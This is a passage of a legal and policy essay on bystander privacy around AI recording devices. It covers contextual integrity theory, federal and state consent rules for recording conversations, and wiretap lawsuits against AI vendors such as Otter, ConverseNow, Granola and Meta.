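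Combinations of factors sometimes reversed these results, as the theory predicts. Participants generally disliked sharing with the government but accepted it for investigating a crime. The Providence police made a similar request of Ring owners after the shooting at Brown University. Participants rejected product recommendations in every scenario.

Whether the owner had told the bystander about the device made no significant difference by itself. This complicates any policy that relies on notice, though the participants did want notice. When the researchers asked an open question about what controls bystanders should have, disclosure was the most common answer, mentioned by 21%. Only 6% mentioned consent or permission, though the rest didn't necessarily oppose it.

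Whether participants played owners or bystanders also had no significant effect once the analysis included the other factors. Yet when Frik and colleagues asked directly whether owners may share bystanders' data, 44% of those playing owners found it acceptable, against 25% of those playing bystanders. The direct question specified neither recipient nor purpose, so participants may have assumed ones that suited their role.

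The study used only imagined indoor scenarios with one device. None involved a stranger on the street or data from several homes, so the study gives better evidence that recipients and purposes matter than it gives about Ana's walk. Surveys also cover only part of the theory. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) observe in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that such work usually identifies the flows people find appropriate and rarely evaluates them.

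There is less evidence on wearables. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses in China, found that wearers and bystanders expect different things in the same settings. *A Two-Week In-the-Wild Study of Screen Filters and Camera Sliders* (2026) cites research in which people thought it less appropriate for a wearable to share their weight or location than their risk of heart disease. A rule that protected only medical data would not account for these judgments.

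### Mixed contexts and changing norms

Ana's pub is open to the public, but it is also where she meets her friends and where the barman works. Nissenbaum warns against defining contexts by place. Roles, activities and purposes define a context, so one room can hold several. The norms of friendship apply when Ana tells a friend about her appointment, and the norms of employment apply when the manager corrects the barman, even though people at the next table can hear both conversations.

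This works for people talking to each other, but a recorder takes in everything at once. Malkin, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) raised this problem for always-listening voice assistants in *Use Case*. They asked whether one conversation can belong to several contexts and whether its participants can disagree about which, but left both questions open. Suppose the friend with the watch is also Ana's colleague. The friend's summary of the evening could be a personal memory or a note about a co-worker, and it might change from the first to the second months later, when she searches her notes before a meeting.

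In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) expects companies to exploit this ambiguity if courts adopt the theory. Nissenbaum compares people who use a search engine to researchers in a library, but Google could call them consumers of its services, and Diamantis finds nothing in the theory that would tell a neutral judge which description to choose. Amazon could similarly describe Ana's street as neighbours looking out for one another, while Ana would describe it as her way to the doctor. Diamantis also objects that the theory evaluates flows by values including autonomy, democracy, efficiency and security without ranking them, so a judge could defend either result for almost any flow.

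Diamantis concedes that every theory of privacy leaves room for judgment, and he offers no replacement. His objection still has force in Ana's case, where the answer depends heavily on how much weight a judge gives to finding dogs and suspects. Scholars who work with the theory have related worries. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarizes a symposium session where speakers argued that AI and online platforms make contexts unstable, and that the theory needs a better account of power.

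Another objection is that the theory favours whatever people already do. Nissenbaum admitted in her 2010 book that the theory's first stage, the comparison with established norms, is "inherently conservative". She replies that there is only a presumption in favour of those norms, which a morally better practice can overcome. She defends the presumption because she thinks established norms tend to reflect a settled compromise among many interests. She accepts that some may just suit the powerful, and hopes that evaluation will identify them.

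In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, Van de Poel (2022) doubts that such a conservative approach can handle technologies that raise new kinds of moral problem. Nissenbaum had partly allowed for this in 2019, writing that an evaluator who finds no earlier practice to compare can go straight to interests, values and purposes. But the whole decision then rests on a weighing of values that Diamantis considers too imprecise to guide a judge.

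Diamantis's most serious objection is that a practice that survives a court challenge can become ordinary, and once people expect it, the presumption in favor of established norms protects it. He argues that consumers' victories last only until the company relaunches the practice in a modified form. If doorbells on every street search for dogs for ten years and nobody stops them, the established norm may come to permit searching streets.

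Nissenbaum's answer is that legitimate expectations depend both on habit and on confidence that the flows support moral and political principles, so a practice does not become right by becoming common. But relying on this answer means giving up the presumption against new practices, which is the part of the theory that most helps Ana. Operators have to justify pooled search while it is new, but once it is familiar, its critics will have to show that it conflicts with those principles.

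## Whose consent does the law on recording conversations require?

Conversation is the main case in which American law already requires someone's consent before a private person's device may pick up other people. These rules are much older than ambient AI devices. Oregon restricted secretly taping face-to-face conversations in 1959, California passed its privacy act in 1967, and Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act in 1968. All three laws make the legality of a recording depend on consent or notice, but they differ on who must consent or be notified.

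### One participant is enough under federal law

The federal Wiretap Act forbids intentionally intercepting an "oral communication". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* limit that term to speech by someone who justifiably expects, under the circumstances, that nobody is intercepting it. Intercepting means acquiring the contents of the speech with a device, and contents include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". Because the definition of intercepting does not mention recording, Siri Recap probably intercepts the conversations it summarizes, even though it keeps no audio.

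The main exception, in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), covers a private person who takes part in the conversation or has the prior consent of someone who does, a rule known as one-party consent. In passing the Act, Congress objected to devices that overheard private conversations "without the consent of any of the parties", so it targeted outsiders with hidden microphones and left people free to record their own conversations with friends. Anyone who breaks the rule faces up to five years in prison and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, a civil suit for damages.

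Consent does not protect someone who records in order to commit a crime, such as blackmail, or a tort (a civil wrong, such as fraud). The intended wrong has to go beyond the recording. In *Caro v. Weintraub* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim over an iPhone recording of a family's conversation about a will, because the only wrong the plaintiff could point to was the recording. Ana would lose for the same reason if she argued only that her friend's secret note-taking invaded her privacy.

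The Act also does little to restrict what happens to a lawful recording afterwards. Its bans on disclosing and using a conversation apply to private people only if somebody intercepted it unlawfully. If the friend's notes were lawful when they were made, she can export them to another app, and that app's operator can search them alongside other people's notes, without anyone breaking the Wiretap Act.

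### *Katz* and talk that strangers can hear

The Act's reference to a justified expectation resembles the test courts take from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents fixed a listening device to the outside of a Los Angeles telephone booth and recorded Charles Katz passing on illegal bets. The government argued there had been no search, since the agents never entered the booth. The Supreme Court answered that a man who shuts the door of a booth and pays for a call is entitled to assume that his words will not be broadcast to the world.

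Courts still use the test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion in *Katz*, which requires that a person actually expect privacy and that society accept that expectation as reasonable. *Katz* limits only the government, but the Wiretap Act applies a similar standard to private people.

The test favours people who talk in private places. *Katz* also established that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Definitions—"Oral Communication"*, part of a manual for prosecutors, Congress thought that people could normally expect privacy in a home or office but not in a jail cell or an open field. A pub table falls somewhere between these, and a judge would consider how loudly Ana spoke and how close the next customers sat. If strangers could hear what she said without a device, she would probably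 have no claim.

Silent video also falls outside the Act, because a picture of two people talking does not normally reveal what they said. Jodka, in *When the Microphone Lives on Your Face*, a guide to smart glasses for employers' lawyers, calls the presence or absence of sound the most important practical point in applying these laws. Lip-reading software might bring silent footage under the Act, because the federal definition of interception covers the "aural or other acquisition" of what somebody said.

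The law on recording conversations gives Ana almost no protection on her walk to the clinic, because the twenty clips show her walking alone and contain no conversation. If she were on the phone as she passed, a doorbell with its microphone on could pick up a few words, but so could any pedestrian beside her.

### Everyone must agree in California

California's central provision, Penal Code section 632, makes it a crime to eavesdrop on or record a "confidential communication" with an electronic amplifying or recording device unless all parties consent. A first offence carries a fine of up to $2,500 and up to a year in jail. Section 631 covers tapping telephone lines, reading messages in transit without everyone's consent, using information from the tap, and helping somebody else do any of this. Plaintiffs have tried to hold AI vendors liable under these sections as eavesdroppers in their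 own right, which is a separate question from whether the device owner broke the law.

A conversation is confidential if the circumstances suggest that any party wants to keep it among the participants. The definition leaves out public gatherings and any situation where the parties "may reasonably expect that the communication may be overheard or recorded". Lower courts disagreed for years about whether the subject matter also had to be secret.

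The California Supreme Court settled which conversations count as confidential in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002). Michael Flanagan's stepmother had installed a voice-activated recorder that taped his telephone calls with his father, including trivial ones such as a request for directions. The court held unanimously that a conversation is confidential, whatever its subject, if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. It accepted that anyone who confides in another person risks having the story repeated, but distinguished this from having an unannounced person or device listen as the story is told. The stepmother testified that the father had agreed to the recorder, which would have been a strong defence under the federal rule, but California law also required his son's consent.

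Civil damages matter more than the criminal penalty. Under California Penal Code section 637.2, an injured person can sue for the greater of $5,000 per violation or three times her actual losses, even if she lost nothing. The jury in Flanagan's case found 24 of 27 calls confidential and awarded him $120,000. The trial judge cut this to $5,000, an appeals court raised it to $10,000, and the California Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to reconsider under the correct definition of "confidential."

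Consent need not be spoken, either in California or under the federal Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions—Other Consensual Interceptions* gives surveillance devices in banks and apartment houses as examples of implied consent. The department's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions—Consensual Law Enforcement Interceptions* explains that the circumstances must show that the person knowingly agreed. If the friend with the watch announces that it is taking notes and everyone keeps talking, they have probably consented. If she stays silent, her argument is much weaker, since people can't tell from a watch that it is listening. Jodka makes the same point about glasses, whose invisibility attracts buyers but also deprives them of their best defence.

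As the devices spread, fewer conversations could count as confidential under California law. If half the customers in a pub wear watches that take notes, Ana may no longer reasonably expect that nobody is recording her, and she would lose the statute's protection without any change in its text. The Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law* quotes an Indiana court that saw this happening with cameras and wrote that such expectations "continually undermine themselves". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis of a California wearables bill that the governor later vetoed, reports a related complaint from the bill's sponsor that existing law assumes people can see the recorder.

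### Eleven states, or thirteen

Published counts of the all-party states differ. Jodka lists thirteen: California, Connecticut, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Washington. The Atlantic Council counts eleven and names only Illinois.

Much of the disagreement comes from states that treat phone calls and in-person conversations differently. Connecticut has an all-party rule for calls but lets a participant record an in-person conversation. Oregon lets a participant record a call but requires anyone recording in person to tell the others, though not to get their agreement. Michigan courts have read the state's statute to let participants record, although it looks like an all-party law. Nevada, which is not on Jodka's list, has an all-party rule for phone calls. For six people around a table, taking Connecticut and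 Michigan off the thirteen leaves eleven, which may be how the Atlantic Council reached its figure.

The federal Wiretap Act applies in every state when nobody in a private conversation has agreed to the recording. The Atlantic Council also understates this protection by treating the Act as useful to bystanders only in states that require all-party consent.

### Why Illinois's law fell and Oregon's survived

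A recording can be a form of speech, so a law that forbids making one may violate the First Amendment. In 2014 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the state's recording law in two cases decided together, *People v. Melongo* and *People v. Clark*. Annabel Melongo had recorded calls with a court official and posted them online, and DeForest Clark had recorded a court hearing and a conversation with the opposing lawyer. The law required everyone's consent to record any conversation, even one that nobody meant to be private. The court accepted that the state could protect private conversations, but found that the law burdened far more speech than that purpose required, because it also criminalized recording a loud argument in the street or a political debate in a park.

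Illinois legislators replaced the law before the end of the year. The new version still requires all-party consent, but only for secret recording of private conversations, which brought it closer to California's law.

Oregon's law forbids recording a face-to-face conversation unless all the participants are "specifically informed". Project Veritas, a conservative group that makes undercover recordings, challenged the law in 2020. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel struck it down in *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* (2023) as a restriction based on the content of speech. Such restrictions must meet a strict test that few pass, and Oregon conceded that its law could not.

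The Ninth Circuit then reheard the case before a larger group of its judges (en banc) and reversed the panel's result. In *Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt* (2025), the court agreed that Project Veritas's newsgathering recordings were protected speech. But the majority held that the law, including its exception for openly recording police at work, was content-neutral, meaning it applied regardless of topic or viewpoint. Such a law needs only to serve a significant interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and to leave people other ways of communicating. The majority thought Oregon's notice rule met this test because reporters can still record after telling people, who can then decide whether to speak.

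Oregon's requirement is easier to meet than the old Illinois one, because a person who gives notice may record somebody who objects. Oregon also exempts open recording at public meetings, rallies and press conferences. These differences explain much, but not all, of why Oregon's law survived and the Illinois law did not. Both laws reached conversations that nobody would call private, and a loud street argument came up as an example in both cases. The Illinois judges treated such examples as a large part of what the law did. The Ninth Circuit majority called them fringe cases and declined to strike down the whole Oregon statute over them. It relied partly on US Supreme Court decisions from 2023 and 2024, after the Illinois judges had ruled, which allow a court to strike down a whole law only if its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

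Judge Kenneth Lee pointed out in dissent that a passer-by who openly films a mayor shouting a racial slur on the pavement would break Oregon's law unless she announced that she was recording sound. Oregon's courts have held that an encounter like this isn't a "meeting," so the exemptions don't cover it. Lee also found it odd that Oregon lets one party secretly record a phone call, where people surely expect more privacy. The majority did not decide whether the law could constitutionally apply to someone like the passer-by.

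The Project Veritas (2025) petition asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the rule goes too far in wholly public settings. The justices declined to hear the case on 6 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Decline to Hear Project Veritas Challenge of Oregon Law*, 2025). Their refusal does not mean they agreed with the Ninth Circuit, but it leaves that court's ruling in place. The ruling binds federal courts in nine western states, including the all-party consent states of California, Montana and Washington.

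The Ninth Circuit opinion helps bystanders in two ways. The judges held that a state may protect private talk in cafés and parks even where others can overhear it, because a recording, unlike a listener's retelling, can be stored indefinitely, edited or used to fake the speaker's voice. They also doubted that routinely deleted footage from a shop's security camera is expression in the way a film is. Judge Mark Bennett would have gone further and held that pressing a record button is not in itself speech. On this reasoning, the owner of a watch that takes notes all day has a weaker free-speech claim than an undercover reporter. An operator objecting to limits on analysing data it already holds would be making a different argument.

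### Ana's table

In a one-party state, the friend with the watch can summarize the evening without telling Ana or the four others, because she is part of the conversation and her consent is enough. The same goes for the friend with the glasses if he films with sound. A still picture sent to Meta's assistant contains no conversation, so the recording laws don't apply to it in any state.

In California, the answer depends first on whether the conversation is confidential. In a corner booth of a pub on a quiet afternoon it could easily be, but in a crowded bar where the next table can hear everything it probably isn't. If it is confidential, the watch's owner needs consent from all five of the others. Without it, she could owe $25,000 for one evening if a court counted a separate $5,000 violation for each person. Ana could recover damages only if she found out about the notes and was willing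 to sue a friend.

The wording of California's statute also raises a question about Siri Recap that the federal Act avoids. The statute applies to someone who uses an "amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop or record, and Apple could argue that a watch that keeps no audio does neither. Ana could answer that a written summary is a record, and that picking up her words through a hidden microphone is eavesdropping even if the sound isn't kept. The feature is too new for a court to have ruled on this.

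California's rule would be stricter if another friend joined by mobile phone. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021) explains that recording a call on a cellular or cordless phone requires everyone's consent, whether or not the conversation is confidential.

Oregon might protect Ana better than California in a noisy pub, because its law does not depend on whether strangers can hear her. The watch's owner would have to tell the table that it was taking notes, but she could then continue even if Ana objected. Oregon exempts an unconcealed recorder at a private meeting where the others should have known about it, so the owner might argue that everyone could see the watch. But someone could see the watch without knowing that it takes notes.

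These answers assume that the watch's owner is a party to the conversation. The U.S. Code does not define "party", but a friend who listens all evening without speaking is probably one, because the others are talking to her. A barman who stops to collect glasses is a harder case. The question matters in a one-party state because being a party may be the only thing that makes the owner's recording lawful. In California, the silent friend needs everyone else's consent either way.

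If a woman goes to the bar and leaves her watch or a meeting recorder listening at the table, she is no longer a party to what the others there say. Even in a state that requires only one party's consent, at least one person who stayed must have agreed to the recording beforehand. Without that consent, she is in much the same position as the eavesdroppers Congress had in mind in 1968, provided that she left the device listening on purpose. The U.S. Code punishes only intentional interception, so a woman who forgot her watch has a defence. It is less clear how a court would treat someone who switched on an all-day recording feature weeks ago and stopped thinking about it.

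The watch's owner is not a participant in the conversation at the next table, and nobody there has consented. Whether she breaks federal law depends on whether those customers could reasonably expect privacy. The law probably protects a whisper that only the microphone could catch, but not a remark that anyone nearby could hear. The federal Act exempts hearing aids only if they restore hearing "to not better than normal". Oregon's law would also cover the quiet conversation, and Judge Lee illustrated its reach with almost this example, a diner secretly recording a nearby table.

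Apple has tuned Siri Recap towards the wearer's own conversations, which should make such captures less common. If one happens in a one-party state, a stranger whispering at the next table has a better legal claim than Ana does, because nobody in the stranger's conversation agreed to be recorded. But the stranger is much less likely to find out, since the notes would be on the phone of somebody she has never met.

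## Is an AI service that records a conversation an eavesdropper?

Ana is unlikely to sue a friend over a watch. People who object to AI recording have mostly sued the vendor, the company that supplies the recording service and usually runs the AI. A vendor can pay more than a friend, and it records enough people for a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

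In California, a wiretapping suit against an AI vendor depends largely on whether the vendor is an outsider to the conversation, because section 631, the state's wiretapping provision, exempts participants. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), an appeals court held that a man who taped his own telephone call had not violated it, since only a third party can listen secretly. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the California Supreme Court let a man sue someone who, at his ex-wife's request, had listened in on his call with her. The court distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an unannounced listener, human or mechanical, hear it as it happens. An AI notetaker resembles both the tape recorder and the listener in some ways.

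### Tape recorder or third party

Courts have split over whether a service that records a conversation is an eavesdropper, as Judge Susan Illston explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), which let *Taylor v. ConverseNow* go ahead. Under the extension test, a vendor that only supplies a tool counts as an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder. In the leading example, *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the software company FullStory had recorded visitors' keystrokes and mouse clicks on Noom's website so that Noom could replay them. The court ruled that FullStory was not a third party because nobody had alleged that it used the recordings itself.

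Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it can use the words for its own purposes, even if it never has. The judge in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), which concerned similar software, relied on the structure of section 631. One clause punishes learning the contents of a message in transit without everyone's consent, and another punishes using information obtained that way. If a vendor became a third party only by using the words, the second clause would add nothing. The judge also pointed out that the court in *Ribas* had not considered what the listener meant to do with the information.

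| What the vendor does with the words | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Stores them in a form it cannot read | Part of the customer | Probably part of the customer |
| Can read them, but uses them only for the customer | Part of the customer | Third party |
| Also trains its own models on them | Third party | Third party |

The tests give different answers only for a vendor that could reuse a conversation but doesn't. No decision settles whether a vendor is an eavesdropper if it stores conversations it can't read, but in *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024) the judge gave weight to the lack of evidence that Amazon's call software was "incapable of using the data for any other purpose". A vendor that could prove its software was incapable of this would have a good argument that it isn't an eavesdropper.

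### A call centre and a pizza order

In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who called several companies' customer-service lines objected to Google software that transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the human agents. According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), Google argued that its service was a tool like a tape recorder. Google also said it had not trained its models on the calls and could do so only with permission. In February 2025 the judge applied the capability test and let the case proceed. A promise not to reuse the calls did not make Google incapable of reusing them, and the permission would have come from the business, not the caller.

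ConverseNow's software answers the telephone for restaurants, in more than a thousand stores across 43 states. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and gave her name, address and card number to what she thought was Domino's. She alleges that ConverseNow had diverted the call to its servers. ConverseNow says on its website that its system learns from millions of live conversations a month, and its privacy policy allows it to use the information to improve its products and advertisements.

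Judge Illston adopted the capability test and found that these allegations made ConverseNow a third party. ConverseNow argued that it was a participant because its software had answered the phone, but she rejected this because Taylor thought she was talking to Domino's. Taylor still has to show that ConverseNow meant to intercept her call, but she doesn't have to show that the company meant to reuse the call. ConverseNow also argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Taylor had also given her card details, and Judge Illston thought this was enough, for now, to make the call confidential.

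The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. A plaintiff who alleges reuse in detail is therefore much more likely to survive the motion. In *Yockey v. Salesforce* the judge at first found the complaint insufficient because it did not show that Salesforce could use customers' chats with Kaiser for anything except passing them to Kaiser. The plaintiffs added details of how Salesforce trained its AI on the chats, and the judge then treated Salesforce as a third party.

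Other judges are wary of stretching a 1967 law this far. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery*, a 2025 case about advertising software on a website, Judge Vince Chhabria called the statute's language "a total mess". According to Perkins Coie's *Court Grants Summary Judgment for CIPA Defendant*, he ruled for the defendant under the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. He sits in the same district as Judge Illston, but trial judges there do not bind one another. Holland & Knight observed in May 2026 that courts had set no bright-line rules and were ruling for both sides.

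### What the Otter ruling decided

Otter makes a program called Notetaker that joins online meetings and transcribes them. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, says that another participant's Notetaker recorded him on a call. His complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), was the first of four class actions that the court combined as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

The plaintiffs allege that Otter gets consent only from the account holder, trains its models on the recordings, and makes voiceprints that identify the same speaker in different meetings. This would link recordings even of people who never signed up. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Otter's privacy policy tells customers to get permission from their co-workers and friends, much as Amazon leaves it to the homeowner to get a courier's consent. According to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend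 US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026), the plaintiffs also say that Notetaker recorded job interviews and medical consultations even after participants tried to disable it.

On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter go ahead. Otter had argued that it only provides a service to the meeting's host. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that she found it plausible that Otter was a third party, because it allegedly kept the conversations and used them to develop its own models and services. Otter would probably be a third party even under the extension test, since the plaintiffs allege that it actually reused the conversations.

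Judge Lee decided only that the allegations against Otter, if true, could make it an eavesdropper. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling when it says the court held that Otter was one.

O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* gives the fullest account of the surviving claims, which include the federal wiretap claim, the main California claim for every plaintiff from that state, and the voiceprint claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law. The federal claim is the most surprising, because the account holder took part in the meeting and had consented. The plaintiffs relied on the Wiretap Act's exception for recording with a criminal or tortious purpose, and Judge Lee found that plausible. The alleged reuse gives them a wrong separate from the recording itself.

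Judge Lee dismissed the claims under computer-hacking laws because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of loss those laws require. She also dismissed the invasion-of-privacy claims of every plaintiff except one, who had described a call with a medical provider. Calling a conversation "private" or "sensitive" was not enough to show that it was confidential; she wanted facts about its substance. She let the plaintiffs amend most of the claims she dismissed.

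This demand for substance fits awkwardly with *Flanagan*, which can protect even trivial conversations. It would also require a plaintiff like Ana to describe her appointment in a court filing to claim that a notetaker had invaded her privacy, though she could ask to sue under a pseudonym.

### Lisota, Granola and SoundHound

Heartland Dental's telephone provider, RingCentral, used AI to transcribe and analyse patients' calls, partly to find missed chances to book appointments. A patient sued both companies under the federal Wiretap Act in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*. A federal court in Illinois dismissed the case on 13 January 2026, so this reuse of the calls did not make RingCentral liable. The National Law Review reports that the court accepted that the patient had suffered an injury that allowed her to sue, but found that the AI was a core part of RingCentral's service.

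The federal Act exempts equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its business. Cahoy, a lawyer who wrote about the ruling, says the court treated improving the AI with call data as "at minimum incidental" to the telephone service. According to LexBlog, the ruling is likely to give other AI call services a powerful defence. It would most help vendors that also carry the call, as RingCentral did. Otter, which joins meetings that Zoom or Google carries, probably has a weaker claim to the exemption.

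The court left the patient free to try again, and the case continues. It did not decide whether Heartland was a party to the calls. In November 2025, a federal court in San Diego had refused to dismiss a claim under California law against Invoca, another vendor of AI for business calls.

Granola's notetaker captures sound directly from its user's microphone and speakers, without sending a visible bot into the meeting. The class action *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in July 2026, alleges that the company advertises this invisibility as a feature. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' argument that people can't consent to a notetaker they don't know about. The plaintiffs concede that Granola can post a message in the meeting's chat or add a watermark to the video, but the user has to turn these on.

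Granola also uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models unless the user opts out, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*. People without an account can't opt out. The California claim looks stronger than the federal one. Because the user consented to the recording, the federal claim depends on showing a wrongful purpose, and the complaint relies partly on the alleged breach of California's recording law to show it. If that breach consists only of the recording, it is hard to see how it could be the separate wrong that federal courts look for.

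*Thompson v. SoundHound AI* concerns how much a recording warning has to disclose. The plaintiff called a Chipotle restaurant and heard a warning that the call would be recorded. She says the warning did not disclose that an AI company was on the line and would use her words to improve its models. If the court agrees, a meeting host who announces "I'm taking notes with an app" may not have obtained consent to what the app's maker does afterwards.

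The tape-recorder comparison also depends on a notetaker serving only one customer. Clifford Chance describes the case of Lindsay Waninger, who lost her job in an online meeting in February 2025. The notetaker Fireflies.ai kept transcribing after she left and then sent her the transcript, which a tape recorder on a colleague's desk would not have done. In the transcript, a former colleague hoped that her replacement would be a "strapping young man". She is suing her employer for sex discrimination, and Fireflies is not accused of anything.

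### When voice assistants woke by accident

Earlier lawsuits involved Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, which sometimes mistake other sounds for their wake word and start recording. In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings and concluded that 153 of them should not have been made. Contractors had listened to the recordings to improve the software. Apple used contractors for Siri in a similar way.

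A company will struggle to argue that people consented to an accidental recording, since nobody in the room meant to make it. But it can argue that a false activation was a mistake, which is a defence under the federal Act. Plaintiffs answered that the companies knew about the mistakes and kept the recordings anyway. Farella Braun + Martel's *A Roadmap to Litigating Privacy Claims* describes a suit against Google with twelve counts. In 2020 the judge dismissed part of the suit and let the plaintiffs amend their complaint.

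Apple and Google both settled without a verdict and denied wrongdoing. Apple agreed in January 2025 to pay $95 million, with payments of up to $20 per device, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million. Amazon had not settled the main private suit over Alexa by July 2025, when a federal judge in Seattle let registered users nationwide sue as a class under Washington's consumer-protection law.

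These outcomes mostly favoured customers. Apple's settlement covered people who had owned or bought a device with Siri, so a dinner guest with an Android phone got nothing even if a misfiring iPhone had recorded her. Registered Alexa users have Amazon accounts, which guests and children in the house usually lack.

People who never accepted the terms have one advantage in that the terms don't bind them. In *B.F. v. Amazon* (2021), Amazon tried to send a suit brought on behalf of children to private arbitration because their parents had agreed to arbitrate. The Ninth Circuit refused because the children had signed nothing.

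### The people in front of Meta's glasses

In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported on Sama, a contractor in Kenya that labelled data for Meta. Workers there said they had reviewed footage from Meta's glasses showing people changing clothes, using the bathroom and having intimate encounters. Some of it showed financial details.

Lawsuits followed within weeks. On 4 March, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu sued Meta and Luxottica, which make the glasses together. Both had bought the glasses and said Meta's privacy promises had misled them. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a 2023 statement that the glasses were "built with privacy at their core". By 26 March, the *Bartone v Meta and Luxottica first amended complaint* (2026) had 19 named plaintiffs.

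*Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), another March complaint, alleges that when a wearer presses a button or says "Hey Meta", the glasses send video and sound through her phone to Meta's servers and on to Sama. The plaintiffs say thousands of workers there label the recordings to train Meta's AI.

Advertising claims fit bystanders poorly, because bystanders saw no advertisement and bought nothing. The *Kimber v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026) mentioned guests, children and strangers in March, and an amended complaint of 31 August added people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. Its main argument about consent, quoted in Hong (2026), *'Feeding the beast'*, is that a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded still cannot have agreed to "the mass amalgamation of their data" or to inspection by workers overseas, because Meta never told her about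 either. The plaintiff in *Thompson* makes much the same argument about a warning that leaves out what happens next.

Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them. According to The Star's *Meta faces US lawsuit over smart glasses privacy* (2026), Meta has said that pictures and videos normally stay on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares them. Meta acknowledges that it may review what people share with its assistant and that contractors do some of this work, but says it filters the data to remove identifying information. The complaint alleges that workers could still see recognizable faces.

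No court is known to have ruled on whether these claims are legally sound. In the latest reported decision, on 17 July 2026, the judge approved three lawyers to lead the combined litigation (Swift, 2026, *US litigation over privacy of Meta AI glasses gets lead plaintiff counsel*). Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes a separate suit, brought in October by a wearer who alleges that his glasses recorded conversations although he had not said the trigger words. His allegation resembles the earlier complaints about Siri.

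Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports on a related case that Meta won in September 2026. A federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Meta's messaging services had captured users' voiceprints, because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened an account. A bystander has made no such agreement about the glasses, but she may well have a Facebook account, and Meta could argue that its terms cover her face and voice wherever it gets them. That argument seems weak for a picture taken by a stranger.

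Someone who appears only in a silent picture will need a legal basis other than wiretap law for a claim, regardless of how many people in Nairobi have viewed the picture.

### A pool that only searches

ConverseNow handled millions of calls a month, but Judge Illston mentioned them only to show that the company was learning from them. A vendor that trained its models on a single call could be a third party under either test. A vendor that could not read its recordings would probably count as an extension of its customers, even if it had a million of them. More recordings increase the damages but don't determine whether the vendor is an eavesdropper. Because these cases are about reuse, it is uncertain how they apply to pooled sensing.

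Suppose a friend at Ana's table had a recorder that uploaded whole conversations, and its vendor trained no models but let every customer search all customers' transcripts. Under the capability test, the vendor would be a third party from the first recording because it could read the words and use them for others. Under the extension test, the vendor would argue that it only stores and searches recordings, as a filing system does. Ana's lawyer could reply that a tape recorder does not let its owner's neighbours search the tapes, and that the vendor serves its own business when it searches one customer's recordings for another. No court has decided this, but I think the lawyer would have the better argument.

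The timing of the vendor's access could matter as much as its purpose. Both the federal Act and section 631 require interception while the words are in transit, so searching a transcript a month later is not interception. If the vendor received the conversation live and unlawfully, California's clause against using the information could cover the later search. If the recorder stored the evening's conversation and uploaded it the next morning, the vendor could argue that it had only received a copy, which is closer to the secondhand repetition that *Ribas* treated more leniently. Section 631 is mainly about telephone lines and messages, so talk across a pub table may fall under section 632 alone, which covers recording and eavesdropping but not searching.

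Ring's Search Party is further still from these cases because neither test applies to clips without conversation, even if the software searches footage from every house on the street.

Anyone suing over a search also has to show that it harmed them. In *Thele v. Google*, users alleged that Google had turned on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, giving it access to their private communications. Bleicher and Landis report that the court dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The court also refused to consider an order against Google, since the plaintiffs could turn the features off. They have since amended their complaint.

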